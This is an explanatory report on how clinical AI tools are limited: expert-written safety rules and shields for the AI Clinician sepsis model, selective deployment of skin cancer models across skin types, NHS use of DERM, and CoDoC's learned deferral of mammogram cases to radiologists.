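The exclusion rule sketched for LabAlert keeps certain patients out of a tool. A hospital can instead include every patient and block certain recommendations, as researchers in London and York tried to do with a model for treating sepsis. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure may fall dangerously, and doctors try to raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Doctors differ widely on the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI Clinician, which recommends a dose of each for an individual patient.

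They built it with reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the best results in the long run. The training data came from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, an American database of intensive care records. The researchers cut each record into four-hour steps and sorted the patients at each step into 750 groups, called states. They sorted the treatments into 25 combinations, made up of five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor. Survival for 90 days earned a reward and death a penalty. From this the software estimated Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after giving treatment a to a patient in state s, and it recommends

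the treatment a with the highest Q(s, a).

The model learned only from treatments doctors had already given, which can lead to poor recommendations for the sickest patients. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes sepsis models that tended to recommend minimal treatment for them. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, while the data included almost no equally ill patients who went untreated. The algorithm therefore estimated that an option doctors rarely tried might be better than treatments with known bad results.

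### From hazards to rules

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried to specify which recommendations the AI Clinician should not make. They followed AMLAS, a method that safety engineers at the University of York developed for machine learning. Engineers start with a harm to the patient, work out how the model could contribute to it, and turn that into a testable requirement. They then use the test results to revise the design. A requirement may include a constraint that stops or corrects a dangerous action.

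Clinicians have not agreed on the right doses in sepsis, and no simulator is good enough to find the safe limits without putting patients at risk. The team therefore drew up a list of hazards using the literature and the advice of expert clinicians, who refined it over several rounds. Since the model recommends doses of two drugs, they looked for ways of giving too much or too little of each, and settled on four hazards. In the table, pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

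| Hazard | Patient's measurements | Unsafe treatment | How often clinicians gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| Overtreated high pressure | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low pressure and too little fluid | Mean arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
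| Fluid overload | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

The rule on untreated low pressure starts from a clinical statement: a septic patient with very low blood pressure should not go without treatment, because sustained low pressure can lead to organ failure and death. To check this, a computer needs to know which pressure to read, how low is very low, and what counts as going without treatment. The team chose mean arterial pressure, roughly the lower blood pressure reading plus a third of the gap between the two readings. They set the limit at 55, and counted a trickle of fluid as no treatment. If x is the patient's record and a is the recommended treatment, the rule is:

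unsafe(x, a) = 1 if mean arterial pressure < 55, vasopressor = 0 and fluid ≤ 20 mL/hour; otherwise 0.

A woman whose blood pressure is 85 over 35 has a mean pressure of about 52, so recommending no vasopressor and 10 mL of fluid an hour for her breaks the rule. If her mean pressure were 56, the same recommendation would pass, although *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives the traditional target in intensive care as above 65. Because there is no agreed cutoff for low pressure, Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison of doctors and the model over a range of thresholds.

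### How often doctors and the model broke the rules

Doctors made one of the four unsafe decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the data, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079 points, 6.6% fewer. It did significantly better than the doctors on three of the hazards, but not on the fourth, which involved patients with low blood pressure and too little fluid.

Surprisingly, doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. Some of these patients were probably doing well otherwise. They tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, so their doctors may have tolerated the low pressure. Others were dying, and their doctors had stopped active treatment. The team had tried to remove such patients from the data but expected some remained.

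The study also did not assess whether patients who received "unsafe" treatment fared worse, so the counts measure departures from the rules, not harm. This makes it hard to judge whether deferring to clinicians would help. If a hospital blocked the model's advice to leave low blood pressure untreated and handed the case to a doctor, the doctor might well leave it untreated too. That could be a sound decision based on information missing from the record, or a mistake by a doctor with too many patients.

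Expert rules have a clear advantage over a limit learned from the same records, because they can bar hazards that were common in those records. A limit that barred any treatment doctors rarely gave would stop a model from withholding treatment from the very sickest patients, but not from leaving low blood pressure untreated, because doctors did that so often. It could also block good treatments. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026), which works with a sepsis benchmark, points out that a treatment is not unsafe merely because doctors rarely gave it.

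### Building the rules into the model

Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI Clinician, subtracting 30 points from the reward wherever a doctor's recorded decision had met one of the four definitions. They found by trial and error that a penalty of this size was needed to change the model's behaviour. The retrained model made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 12% fewer than the doctors and about 6% fewer than the original model. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often.

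The researchers concluded that safety had improved without much loss of performance. The model's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, against 0 for the doctors, and some fall was inevitable once the reward included penalties. These values are weak evidence, though. They come from off-policy evaluation, which uses old records to estimate how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody followed. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains how this can overrate a terrible policy. If a model withholds all treatment from critical patients, hardly any real cases match its advice, so the deaths among those patients barely affect its estimated value. If the 2022 scale ran from −100 to 100, as the 2018 one did, a value of 99.5 would also mean that almost everyone survives, whereas about 19% of the patients in the original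 data had died within 90 days.

Most of the unsafe recommendations remained after the retraining, even by the team's own count. A penalty lowers the value the model assigns to an action but doesn't rule the action out. Suppose the model assigns 60 to giving no treatment and 20 to the best safe treatment. A 30-point penalty lowers the 60 to 30, which is still higher than 20, so the model still recommends no treatment.

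Grouping patients may weaken the penalty further. If the retrained model still sorts patients into states as the 2018 model did, patients with different blood pressures can share a state and get the same advice. For example, if a fifth of the untreated patients in a state had a mean pressure below 55, the average penalty for no treatment in that state would be 6 points. Also, the penalty applies only to what doctors did, so an unsafe treatment that no doctor gave in a state is not penalized there.

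The alternative is to enforce the rule outside the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they take effect. With a fixed menu of 25 treatments, the shield can remove the forbidden ones. It uses the patient's own blood pressure instead of the state's average, so it blocks every listed recommendation unless a measurement is wrong. Applied to the original AI Clinician, it would have blocked 20,079 recommendations and left coverage at 98%. Festor and colleagues describe constraints as a way to limit a model's actions, but they tested penalties instead.

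*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two approaches in a toy world where software must cross a grid without slipping into lava. With only a penalty for slipping, the software learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept slipping throughout training. With a shield, it rarely slipped. That shield calculated every risk from a complete model of the grid, and nobody has such a model for a patient with sepsis.

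A learned rule has the advantage that the model can look ahead. A shield against fluid overload does nothing until the patient has accumulated more than 10 litres, whereas a model trained with penalties could learn to recommend less fluid earlier. A hospital could use both, but it would still have to decide what happens after the shield blocks a recommendation. Showing the model's next choice keeps coverage at 100%, but if the model has just advised leaving a dangerously low blood pressure untreated, its second choice may also be unsafe. Leaving the decision to the doctor seems safer, provided the doctor knows that the model's advice was blocked and why.

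### What the four rules miss

None of the four rules can apply to about 84% of the data points, whatever the model recommends. Festor and colleagues mention several hazards they left out, such as giving a rapid dose of fluid to someone with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. Jia, Burden and Lawton (2020) noted another in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, which is that such models consider only the patient's current state when they recommend a vasopressor dose. None of the four rules compares the new dose with the previous one, so a jump from the lowest dose to the highest would pass unless the patient's pressure was already above 95.

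A recommendation can also satisfy a rule without removing the hazard. Even the smallest dose of vasopressor satisfies the rule on untreated low blood pressure, whether or not it raises the pressure. The retrained model's shift to low doses may have been a real improvement, or some of those doses may have satisfied the rule without correcting the low pressure, and the counts don't show which.

The four rules never contradict each other. A patient whose blood pressure and fluid are both too low triggers two of them, which together rule out five or six of the 25 treatments, leaving at least 19. But rules could conflict if the hospital added one against giving any fluid to patients with heart failure. For a heart failure patient with low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, every treatment would then break a rule, because one rule would forbid giving fluid and another would forbid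 withholding it. A shield would block all 25 treatments and the case would go to a doctor, which is probably right. A model trained with penalties for breaking the rules would still recommend a treatment, with no sign that the rules conflicted.

The rule on high blood pressure is wrong for some patients. After a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain), the brain's arteries can go into spasm, and doctors may use vasopressors to keep blood pressure abnormally high, which the rule labels as unsafe. If a shield enforces the rule, an engineer can add an exception in an afternoon, provided the diagnosis is in the record. But if the rule was a penalty during training, the model has already learned to treat deliberate, possibly correct decisions as mistakes, and someone has to retrain it.

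The measurements can also be misleading. Festor and colleagues call central venous pressure a poor proxy for the amount of fluid in the circulation, but used it because the database had no better one. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* warns that some fluid losses are never entered in the electronic record, so software may recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged. A rule based on the same record can't account for those losses either.

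### Tests with clinicians since 2022

All of this work used old records. Whether bad advice affects a patient also depends on the doctor, and later experiments tested how doctors respond to advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive care doctors written cases on a computer. Seeing the AI Clinician's dose shifted their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL an hour relative to doctors who saw no advice. Adding a simple explanation made no substantial difference. The advice influenced the doctors even though they rated their likelihood of using such a system at only about 2 to 2.5 out of 5.

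For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and received unsafe advice about two of them. The researchers invented all the advice, so the experiment tested the doctors, not the AI Clinician. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases where the doctors asked for a senior opinion. When the nurse argued with them, two junior doctors changed their minds and let an unsafe dose through.

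These doctors were under no time pressure and the unsafe doses were extreme, yet the first doctor to see each one failed to stop roughly one in six. A shield would catch every dose like these if someone had listed them. That is a good reason not to rely on the doctor alone, though the doctor may notice dangers that nobody listed.

There is little evidence from real patients. The UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* summary describes a study in two hospital trusts that would first run the model in "shadow mode", hidden from the doctors on duty. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* entry lists a follow-up that was to use the model at the bedside in four intensive care units and enrol 64 participants. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* entry gives the follow-up's status as unknown and its last update as February 2023. Neither study's results appear to have been published. More broadly, *From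 Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review from September 2026, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

The plan for the bedside study limits which patients can take part, as well as what the model can recommend. It excludes anyone whom doctors have decided not to give vasopressors and anyone they expect to die within 24 hours. This would remove many of the patients whose low blood pressure doctors deliberately leave untreated. A septic patient with a brain haemorrhage could still enter the study, and their doctor would have to know when to ignore the rule on high blood pressure.

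## Whether to leave out patients whom a skin cancer model serves poorly

The rules for the AI Clinician blocked doses that experts considered dangerous, but often nobody knows whether a model is dangerous for a group of patients, because its training data included hardly any of them. In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) describe three options for this situation. Developers can wait until the model works well for every group (delayed deployment), release it for everyone once it works well for most patients (expedited deployment), or release it only for the groups in which it performs well and leave everyone else to doctors (selective deployment). Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that selective deployment is sometimes right, even when the people left out belong to a group with a long history of mistreatment.

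### Breast cancer in men and melanoma in dark skin

The easier of their two examples is a University of Cambridge model that predicts how patients with breast cancer will fare under different treatments. The researchers built it from the records of almost a million women and left men out. Only about 1% of breast cancer patients are men, and the disease differs enough between the sexes that data on women are a poor guide to how it affects men. Men with breast cancer are also 35% more likely than women to die of it, so the model helps the group that already had better outcomes.

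Vandersluis and Savulescu still think the researchers did the right thing, because women benefit, men lose nothing they had before, and a model extended to men using very little data might have recommended the wrong treatments for them. Withholding the model from women would be "levelling down", a philosophers' term for making some people worse off for the sake of equality without helping anyone.

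Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is the harder example. In the United States, about 30 light-skinned people get it for every dark-skinned person, and dark-skinned patients tend to be diagnosed later and do worse. Vandersluis and Savulescu discuss DermAssist, a Google phone app for skin conditions released in Europe in 2021. Dermatologists sort skin into six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, from the palest (1) to the darkest (6). Google's published work on the underlying model used 46 samples from type 6 skin among 16,530 for training, and one among 4,146 for validation. Google said it gathered more data before the launch, but there is no public information on how the app performs in real use. Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore ask, hypothetically, what Google should do if the app helped light-skinned patients and harmed dark-skinned ones.

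| Option | Light-skinned patients | Dark-skinned patients |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed deployment | Usual care | Usual care |
| Expedited deployment | Better than usual care | Worse than usual care |
| Selective deployment | Better than usual care | Usual care |

If the table is right, selective deployment is at least as good for each group as either alternative. This conclusion assumes that the model would harm dark-skinned patients and that leaving them out doesn't change the care they get.

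Some people will object that those who are already worse off should not have to wait while others benefit. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply with the philosopher Derek Parfit's Priority View, which gives benefits to worse-off people extra weight, but not unlimited weight. A little arithmetic shows what this comes to. Let g be the average gain to a light-skinned patient from the model, c the average cost to a dark-skinned patient of being left out, and w the number of times more that a dark-skinned patient's gains and losses count. With 30 light-skinned patients for every dark-skinned one, selective deployment is better than delay when

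30 × g > w × c.

If c is zero, this holds however large w is. If w is 3, delay is better only if c is more than ten times g. c also includes anything dark-skinned patients would have gained from a delay, such as more pressure on the company to collect their data. The answer therefore depends largely on whether c is close to zero.

Vandersluis and Savulescu distinguish offering an app only for light skin from turning dark-skinned people away from an emergency room, which would be blatantly racist. A hospital can decide to open its doors, but nobody can simply decide to have an accurate model for dark skin. They admit that the distinction isn't clean, since the data may be missing because nobody tried very hard to get them. This admission is awkward in Google's case, because they describe it as a $1.5 trillion company that could presumably afford representative samples. They have to assume,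 for the sake of argument, that money alone would not solve the problem quickly.

### When to delay, release to everyone or select

If a model would do more good than harm for the patients it serves poorly, Vandersluis and Savulescu would release it for everyone, with accurate figures on how well it works in each group. DermAssist might meet this condition. It seems to raise many false alarms in dark-skinned patients, but they may still benefit overall, despite the worry and expense, if those alarms lead more of them to see a specialist and get effective treatment.

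If the model would do the group more harm than good and neither staff nor software can tell who belongs to it, Vandersluis and Savulescu favour delaying the model for everybody until it works reasonably well for that group too. If staff or software can identify the group, selective deployment becomes an option. It is easiest to justify when leaving the group out does them no additional harm, doctors can look after them properly without the model, and nobody could collect the missing data soon, as with a rare disease. It would be much harder to justify for diabetes than for melanoma, because diabetes affects darker-skinned people disproportionately and there are plenty of opportunities to collect data on them. Vandersluis and Savulescu don't try to say exactly when selective deployment is justified.

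It can be impossible to tell whether a model helps or harms a group of patients. A single validation sample of the darkest skin type, for instance, provides almost no evidence either way. Vandersluis and Savulescu would also withhold a model from patients for whom it may perform "unpredictably". That is sensible, but in those cases "worse than usual care" in the table is a guess.

They think developers and health services owe the excluded patients a good deal in return. Developers should tell these patients that the tool leaves them out, why, and when that should change. Developers should also collect the missing data urgently, even if each additional patient costs more to include. Health services should make it easier and cheaper for these patients to see a clinician, and train clinicians to examine a wider range of people. Health services should also consider more sensitive testing for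 the group, which would mean some unnecessary biopsies but fewer missed cancers.

A company might sell a version for the majority and never develop one for the rest. Vandersluis and Savulescu recognise this risk and want regulators to check that a staggered release has a good scientific reason and that the plan for the remaining patients goes ahead on time. Without such enforcement, c could become quite large.

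### Groups that nobody can name

Hospitals can easily identify men with breast cancer. But Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), including Vandersluis, point out in *Generalization* that the patients for whom a model is unreliable may not correspond to a particular sex, age or ethnicity, and that a combination of traits may define them. For example, a skin model might do well on dark skin and on scarred skin but badly on scars in dark skin. The Stanford interviews relied on people to think of such groups, and perhaps nobody would think of this one.

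Novelty filters and confidence thresholds can be used without anyone naming the group, but they may fail on unfamiliar patients, the people they are meant to protect. Goetz and colleagues therefore recommend that a human always take part in medium- and high-risk decisions about individual patients. They also note that researchers already routinely leave people out, often with little explanation. Many drop records with "too many" missing values, and the cutoff varies greatly between studies.

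Goetz and colleagues are more comfortable with exclusions based on biology, such as sex, than with ones based on social categories, such as gender, because the latter may perpetuate past injustices. Skin colour is hard to classify this way, because pigment is biological and changes how a lesion looks in a photograph, but the shortage of photographs is partly social. Goetz and colleagues do not endorse selective deployment, but say that hospitals that use it should send excluded patients to an expert clinician so that their standard of care is equivalent.

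### Would including these patients harm them?

Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), in *Mitigated deployment strategy for ethical AI in clinical settings*, would use the model for everyone and build safety nets for underrepresented groups into the clinical workflow. Clinicians would work with the model, and evaluating it after release would provide real-world data for improving it. Their approach challenges the premise that including these patients would harm them, since a wrong prediction does little damage if somebody catches it in time. It would also produce evidence about how the model performs on these groups, which excluding them would prevent.

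Vandersluis and Savulescu could answer that a safety net works only if clinicians notice the model's errors, and the doctors in the mock intensive care ward failed to stop some extreme ones. A clinician could instead ignore the model and assess each patient from scratch, but then the patient is really getting human care. They make much the same point about DermAssist, which apparently sends some questionable images to a human. They think this could be an elegant way to serve underrepresented patients, but compare it to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess "machine" with a man hidden inside. Still, if a safety net made a harmful model beneficial, by their own test the model would have to be released to everyone, so the disagreement is largely about whether safety nets work.

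Whether excluding a group helps depends, as in the earlier worked example, on how the model compares with the clinicians who take over, so lower accuracy in that group isn't enough to establish harm. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites a meta-analysis of skin models in which the AUROC (the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it) was 0.07 lower for Fitzpatrick types 4 to 6 than for types 1 to 3. That gap is between groups of patients, not between models and clinicians. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* concludes that medical AI in real-world use often outperforms clinicians overall and loses that advantage in disadvantaged groups, but is not significantly worse than clinicians there. If that holds for skin cancer, the harm premise often fails. But "not significantly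 worse" can also mean that a study was too small to detect a difference, and the local clinicians may themselves perform poorly.

Sometimes a model isn't good enough for anybody. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* reports a test of ChatGPT and three consumer skin apps, which got 25.0% of diagnoses right for the lightest skin and 18.4% for the darkest. Restricting such apps to light-skinned users would be pointless. Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge that a large benefit from DermAssist for light-skinned patients is an unproven assumption.

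### Would leaving them out keep their care the same?

Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025), in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, disputes the other premise. If models take over most diagnosis, human expertise may decline in the long run, and small excluded groups, such as people with rare diseases, would still depend on it. The dark-skinned patient in the bottom row of the table would get "usual care" at first, when c in the notation above is near zero, but that care might be worse in twenty years, which would make c larger.

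The reply that exclusion is only temporary doesn't help much, because Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that there may never be enough data for some very small groups, and those are the groups Feldblyum Le Blevennec is worried about. Their better answer is that clinicians' expertise declines because models are used on the majority. Delaying deployment would prevent the decline, but if no model can ever serve a group, the delay would have to last forever and everybody else would go without. Expedited deployment wouldn't save the expertise either. The remaining option is to pay to preserve it, perhaps by keeping specialist centres open or having trainees diagnose some cases without help. Feldblyum Le Blevennec argues that preserving expertise is essential if hospitals are to deploy these models ethically. Vandersluis and Savulescu already ask for better training of clinicians, so they could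 accept this as one more duty, although it would be expensive and have no end date.

### What the NHS does with DERM

England's National Health Service (NHS) has had to choose between these options for DERM, a product from the London company Skin Analytics. DERM assesses skin lesions after a GP has urgently referred a patient for suspected cancer. Staff photograph the lesion using a smartphone with a magnifying lens, and the software gives it a label such as melanoma, actinic keratosis (a pre-cancer) or benign. If the lesion has features of more than one type, DERM picks the more serious. The "benign" label matters most here because it can take the patient off the urgent pathway without a dermatologist reviewing the case.

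The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on treatments and technologies. Its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS used DERM at all. The final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while hospitals and the company collect evidence, and calls for a healthcare professional to review the cases of people with black or brown skin. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 25 NHS trusts already used DERM by October 2026, and that a rollout across the 18 trusts in the South East will cover another 9 million people.

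The table combines NICE's guidance with the fuller list of ineligible lesions in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), a study of one trust in north-west England.

| Patient or lesion | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Patient under 18, or with four or more lesions | Clinician, without DERM |
| Lesion on the palms, soles, nails, genitals or mucous membranes | Clinician, without DERM |
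| Lesion that is ulcerated, wider than 2.3 cm, already biopsied, or obscured by hair, a tattoo or a scar | Clinician, without DERM |
| DERM says pre-cancer or cancer | NHS dermatologist reviews the case |
| DERM says benign, patient has black or brown skin | Healthcare professional reviews the case |
| DERM says benign, any other patient | DERM alone, if the trust uses it autonomously |

Most of these exclusions are not based on age, sex or ethnicity, as Goetz and colleagues would expect. But a rule that excludes certain body parts can affect ethnic groups differently. NICE notes that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, which carry a higher risk of cancer. Patients with these lesions usually go straight to a dermatologist, so the exclusion probably protects them if the dermatologist can see them soon.

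NHS England's response to the guidance, *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, recommends the second read for black and brown skin throughout the three years. It also advises trusts to get each patient's informed consent, and to consider a second read for all patients when first introducing DERM.

### How accurate DERM is, and for whom

About 25% of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible for DERM, according to company data in NICE's assessment. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer. In the same company data, DERM flagged 97% of cancers (its sensitivity). In its economic model, the company assumed that DERM clears 42% of non-cancers (its specificity).

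Out of 1,000 referrals, DERM would assess about 750. If cancer is as common among the eligible lesions as among the rest, 45 of the 750 would be cancers. DERM would miss one or two of the 45 and clear about 296 of the other 705, so it could discharge roughly 30% of all referrals, the figure NHS England gives. About 99.5% of the lesions it cleared would be free of cancer, which fits the company's claim, reported by Stanciuc, that DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out cancer. The 99.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because discharging people at random would be right 94% of the time.

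Comparisons of DERM with dermatologists are mixed. In one study that NICE reviewed, DERM had a sensitivity of 94.0% against 97.0% for dermatologists looking at images, with similar specificity. In another, it had a sensitivity of 96.0% against 93.8% for dermatologists seeing patients in person, but a specificity of only 45.0% against 77.4%. The differences in sensitivity were small enough to be due to chance, but the gap in specificity was too large for that. With DERM, many people without cancer would stay on the urgent pathway when a face-to-face appointment would have cleared them.

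Earnshaw and colleagues followed the first 1,230 lesions in their trust's DERM pathway, starting in November 2024. A dermatologist reviewed every discharge. DERM could not analyse the images of 208 lesions, so a human had to assess them. For 274 lesions (22.3%), patients left the pathway without an in-person appointment. Among lesions with biopsy results, DERM's sensitivity was 95.3% and its specificity was 21%. The specificity is misleadingly low because dermatologists rarely biopsy obviously harmless lesions.

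DERM had suggested a diagnosis in 311 of the reviewed cases, and in four of these it had called a cancer benign (three basal cell carcinomas and one squamous cell carcinoma). A 99.5% success rate would mean one or two such errors on average, though four could still be bad luck. DERM had also labelled three other cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis, a pre-cancer. Those patients saw a dermatologist because the trust did not discharge people with a pre-cancer label. A trust that did could have missed these cancers.

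These data provide little evidence about dark skin. Only four of the 1,230 lesions belonged to patients recorded as African and 16 to patients recorded as Asian, and 195 had no ethnicity recorded. In the two comparative studies, 0% and 1% of the participants had black skin. Skin Analytics says that DERM has correctly identified every melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma it has assessed in patients with skin types 5 and 6 since 2020. How encouraging that is depends on the number of cancers. If DERM missed none of 30 cancers, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take about 60 cancers with no misses.

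Black and Asian people account for under 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses, so finding 60 cancers in these groups would mean finding at least 12,000 in total. The company says it has already found more than 25,000, so it may have enough cases or be close. However, ethnicity is only a rough guide to skin type, and DERM doesn't assess palms and soles. As of March 2026, NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* still rated the evidence on black and brown skin as limited. If wide use can produce the missing data within a few years, one of the conditions that made exclusion easier to justify no longer holds.

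### Who gets the better deal

The NHS policy is mostly mitigated deployment. DERM assesses eligible adults of every skin colour, with a human reader as a safeguard for people with black or brown skin. The policy is selective only about whose lesions DERM may clear by itself. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) offer a way to justify this in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* They multiply the probability of a harm by its severity and by how uncertain both are, and ask for more human oversight as the result rises. By this measure, DERM needs closer supervision on dark skin even if the best estimate of its accuracy is the same as on lighter skin, because the estimate is less certain.

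Patients under the restriction may get the safer service, because a dermatologist also reviews their cases. If DERM alone catches 95% of cancers, this second read could raise that to about 98%, according to the external group that reviewed the evidence for NICE. Light-skinned patients don't get a second read if their trust uses DERM autonomously. For the 1,000 referrals above, adding one would mean reviewing about 300 cases to find one or two more cancers. At the company's price of £17 a review, that is under £4,000 for each extra cancer found. The dermatologists' time is probably a bigger drawback than the price. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* covers 14,500 cases at two NHS hospitals, where the second reader overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM had suggested. Reviewing everybody could therefore cancel much of the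 saving.

The 98% may not apply to dark skin. Skin Analytics told NICE that healthcare professionals are less accurate at assessing skin lesions in Black and Asian patients, and that GPs more often put these patients on non-urgent waiting lists, where they may wait up to 12 months. The company has an interest in saying so, but dermatologists plausibly get little practice with skin cancer in these patients. NICE's figures imply about 43,000 cancers a year among urgent referrals, so fewer than about 220 would be in Black and Asian people. The NHS in England had 659 consultant dermatologists in 2021, so each would see less than one such cancer every three years on average. The expertise that Feldblyum Le Blevennec wants to preserve is already limited for these patients, and money might be better spent on training GPs, whose mistakes happen before DERM assesses the patient.

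The rule is also unclear for patients with type 4 skin. NICE describes white skin as types 1 to 3 and black or brown skin as types 5 and 6. In *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*, the company's founder, Daly, also takes the review to cover types 5 and 6. The trust therefore has to decide whether the review covers type 4.

### How intended use gives a limit legal form

An exclusion such as "not for under-18s" has a legal force in a device's intended use that it would lack in a hospital policy. The intended use is the manufacturer's statement of what the device does, for which patients and in what setting. A hospital can change its own exclusion rule at any time, but it can't change the intended use. Regulators in Europe, the UK and the US assess a device for its intended use, so approval for adults does not extend to children. If a doctor used DERM on a 15-year-old's mole,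 the certificate would not cover that use, and the hospital itself would probably have to answer for the result.

Intended use can also determine whether a human must be involved. According to *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a 2024 white paper from the consultancy Edge Health, a tool like DERM needs Class IIa certification under the UK scheme or Class III under the European one to work autonomously in the NHS. DERM has the European Class III mark, the highest class.

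Such a limit can exclude a product however accurate it is. NICE's 2024 draft covered both tools, but NICE dropped the rival product, Moleanalyzer pro, from the final guidance because it is intended to help doctors decide whether to biopsy a pigmented lesion, not to triage urgent referrals.

The weakness of this kind of limit is that the manufacturer writes it. Google presented DermAssist as a search tool, and under the older European rules it carried a Class I mark, for which manufacturers certify their own products. Vandersluis and Savulescu report the criticism that patients might nevertheless rely on it for life-and-death decisions. A company can also widen the limit by getting a new certification. For example, the version of DERM in NICE's guidance needs a lens attached to the phone, but in June 2026 Skin Analytics (2026) announced that a new version, DERM Zero, was certified for an ordinary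 smartphone.

The review for black and brown skin has no such legal force. DERM's intended use, as NICE describes it, covers adults and doesn't mention skin colour, so a trust that skipped the review would be ignoring national guidance but still using the device as certified. NICE expects professionals to take its guidance fully into account, and it can revise or withdraw the recommendation if the company doesn't produce the evidence. NICE will reconsider the review after three years. The age limit has no end date, and lifting it would probably take a separate study, since DERM doesn't assess children in routine care.

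## Learning from medical scans which cases to hand to a radiologist

Clinicians, engineers and regulators wrote most of the limits described so far. A hospital with a large store of old scans can instead learn the limit from them. It compares a trained model with its own radiologists on cases where the true diagnosis is now known, and accepts the model's predictions only for the kinds of cases where the model did better.

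### How CoDoC chooses which scores to defer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023) describes a system of this kind called CoDoC, which came mainly from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. CoDoC needs three facts about each old case: the model's score from 0 to 1 for how likely the disease is, the clinician's reading of the scan, and the true outcome, for instance from a biopsy. It doesn't need the scan itself, according to DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*.

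Suppose the old cases include 200 women with breast cancer and 10,000 without. The model gives 10 of the women with cancer and 300 of the others a score between 0.2 and 0.3, which is too low for it to report cancer, so it misses all 10. Radiologists caught six of the 10 and wrongly recalled 30 of the 300 for more tests. Deferring everyone in this range would raise sensitivity by 3 percentage points (6 of 200) and lower specificity by 0.3 points (30 of 10,000). Deferring them is worthwhile unless the hospital gives specificity more than ten times the weight of sensitivity.

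CoDoC makes this comparison for every score. Let z be the score and λ the weight on sensitivity, between 0 and 1, with 1 − λ on specificity. Where the model would report no cancer, the system should defer if

λ × P(score is z and clinician says cancer, given cancer) > (1 − λ) × P(score is z and clinician says cancer, given no cancer).

Where the model would report cancer, a clinician can help by clearing healthy women and do harm by missing cancers, so the system should defer if

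(1 − λ) × P(score is z and clinician says no cancer, given no cancer) > λ × P(score is z and clinician says no cancer, given cancer).

These probabilities are hard to estimate from so few cancers. If radiologists had caught two of the 10 instead of six, the gain would shrink from 3 points to 1. An older method, threshold search, tries many pairs of cut-offs and keeps the pair that would have worked best on the old cases, but many pairs often tie, and the data give no reason to prefer one of them. CoDoC first smooths the counts across neighbouring scores, then defers wherever the smoothed comparison favours the clinician. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical results when data were plentiful, and that smoothing did better on new cases when data were scarce.

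The model then scores each new scan, and CoDoC checks whether the score falls in a deferral range. If it does, clinicians read the scan as usual, without AI. Otherwise, CoDoC accepts the model's answer.

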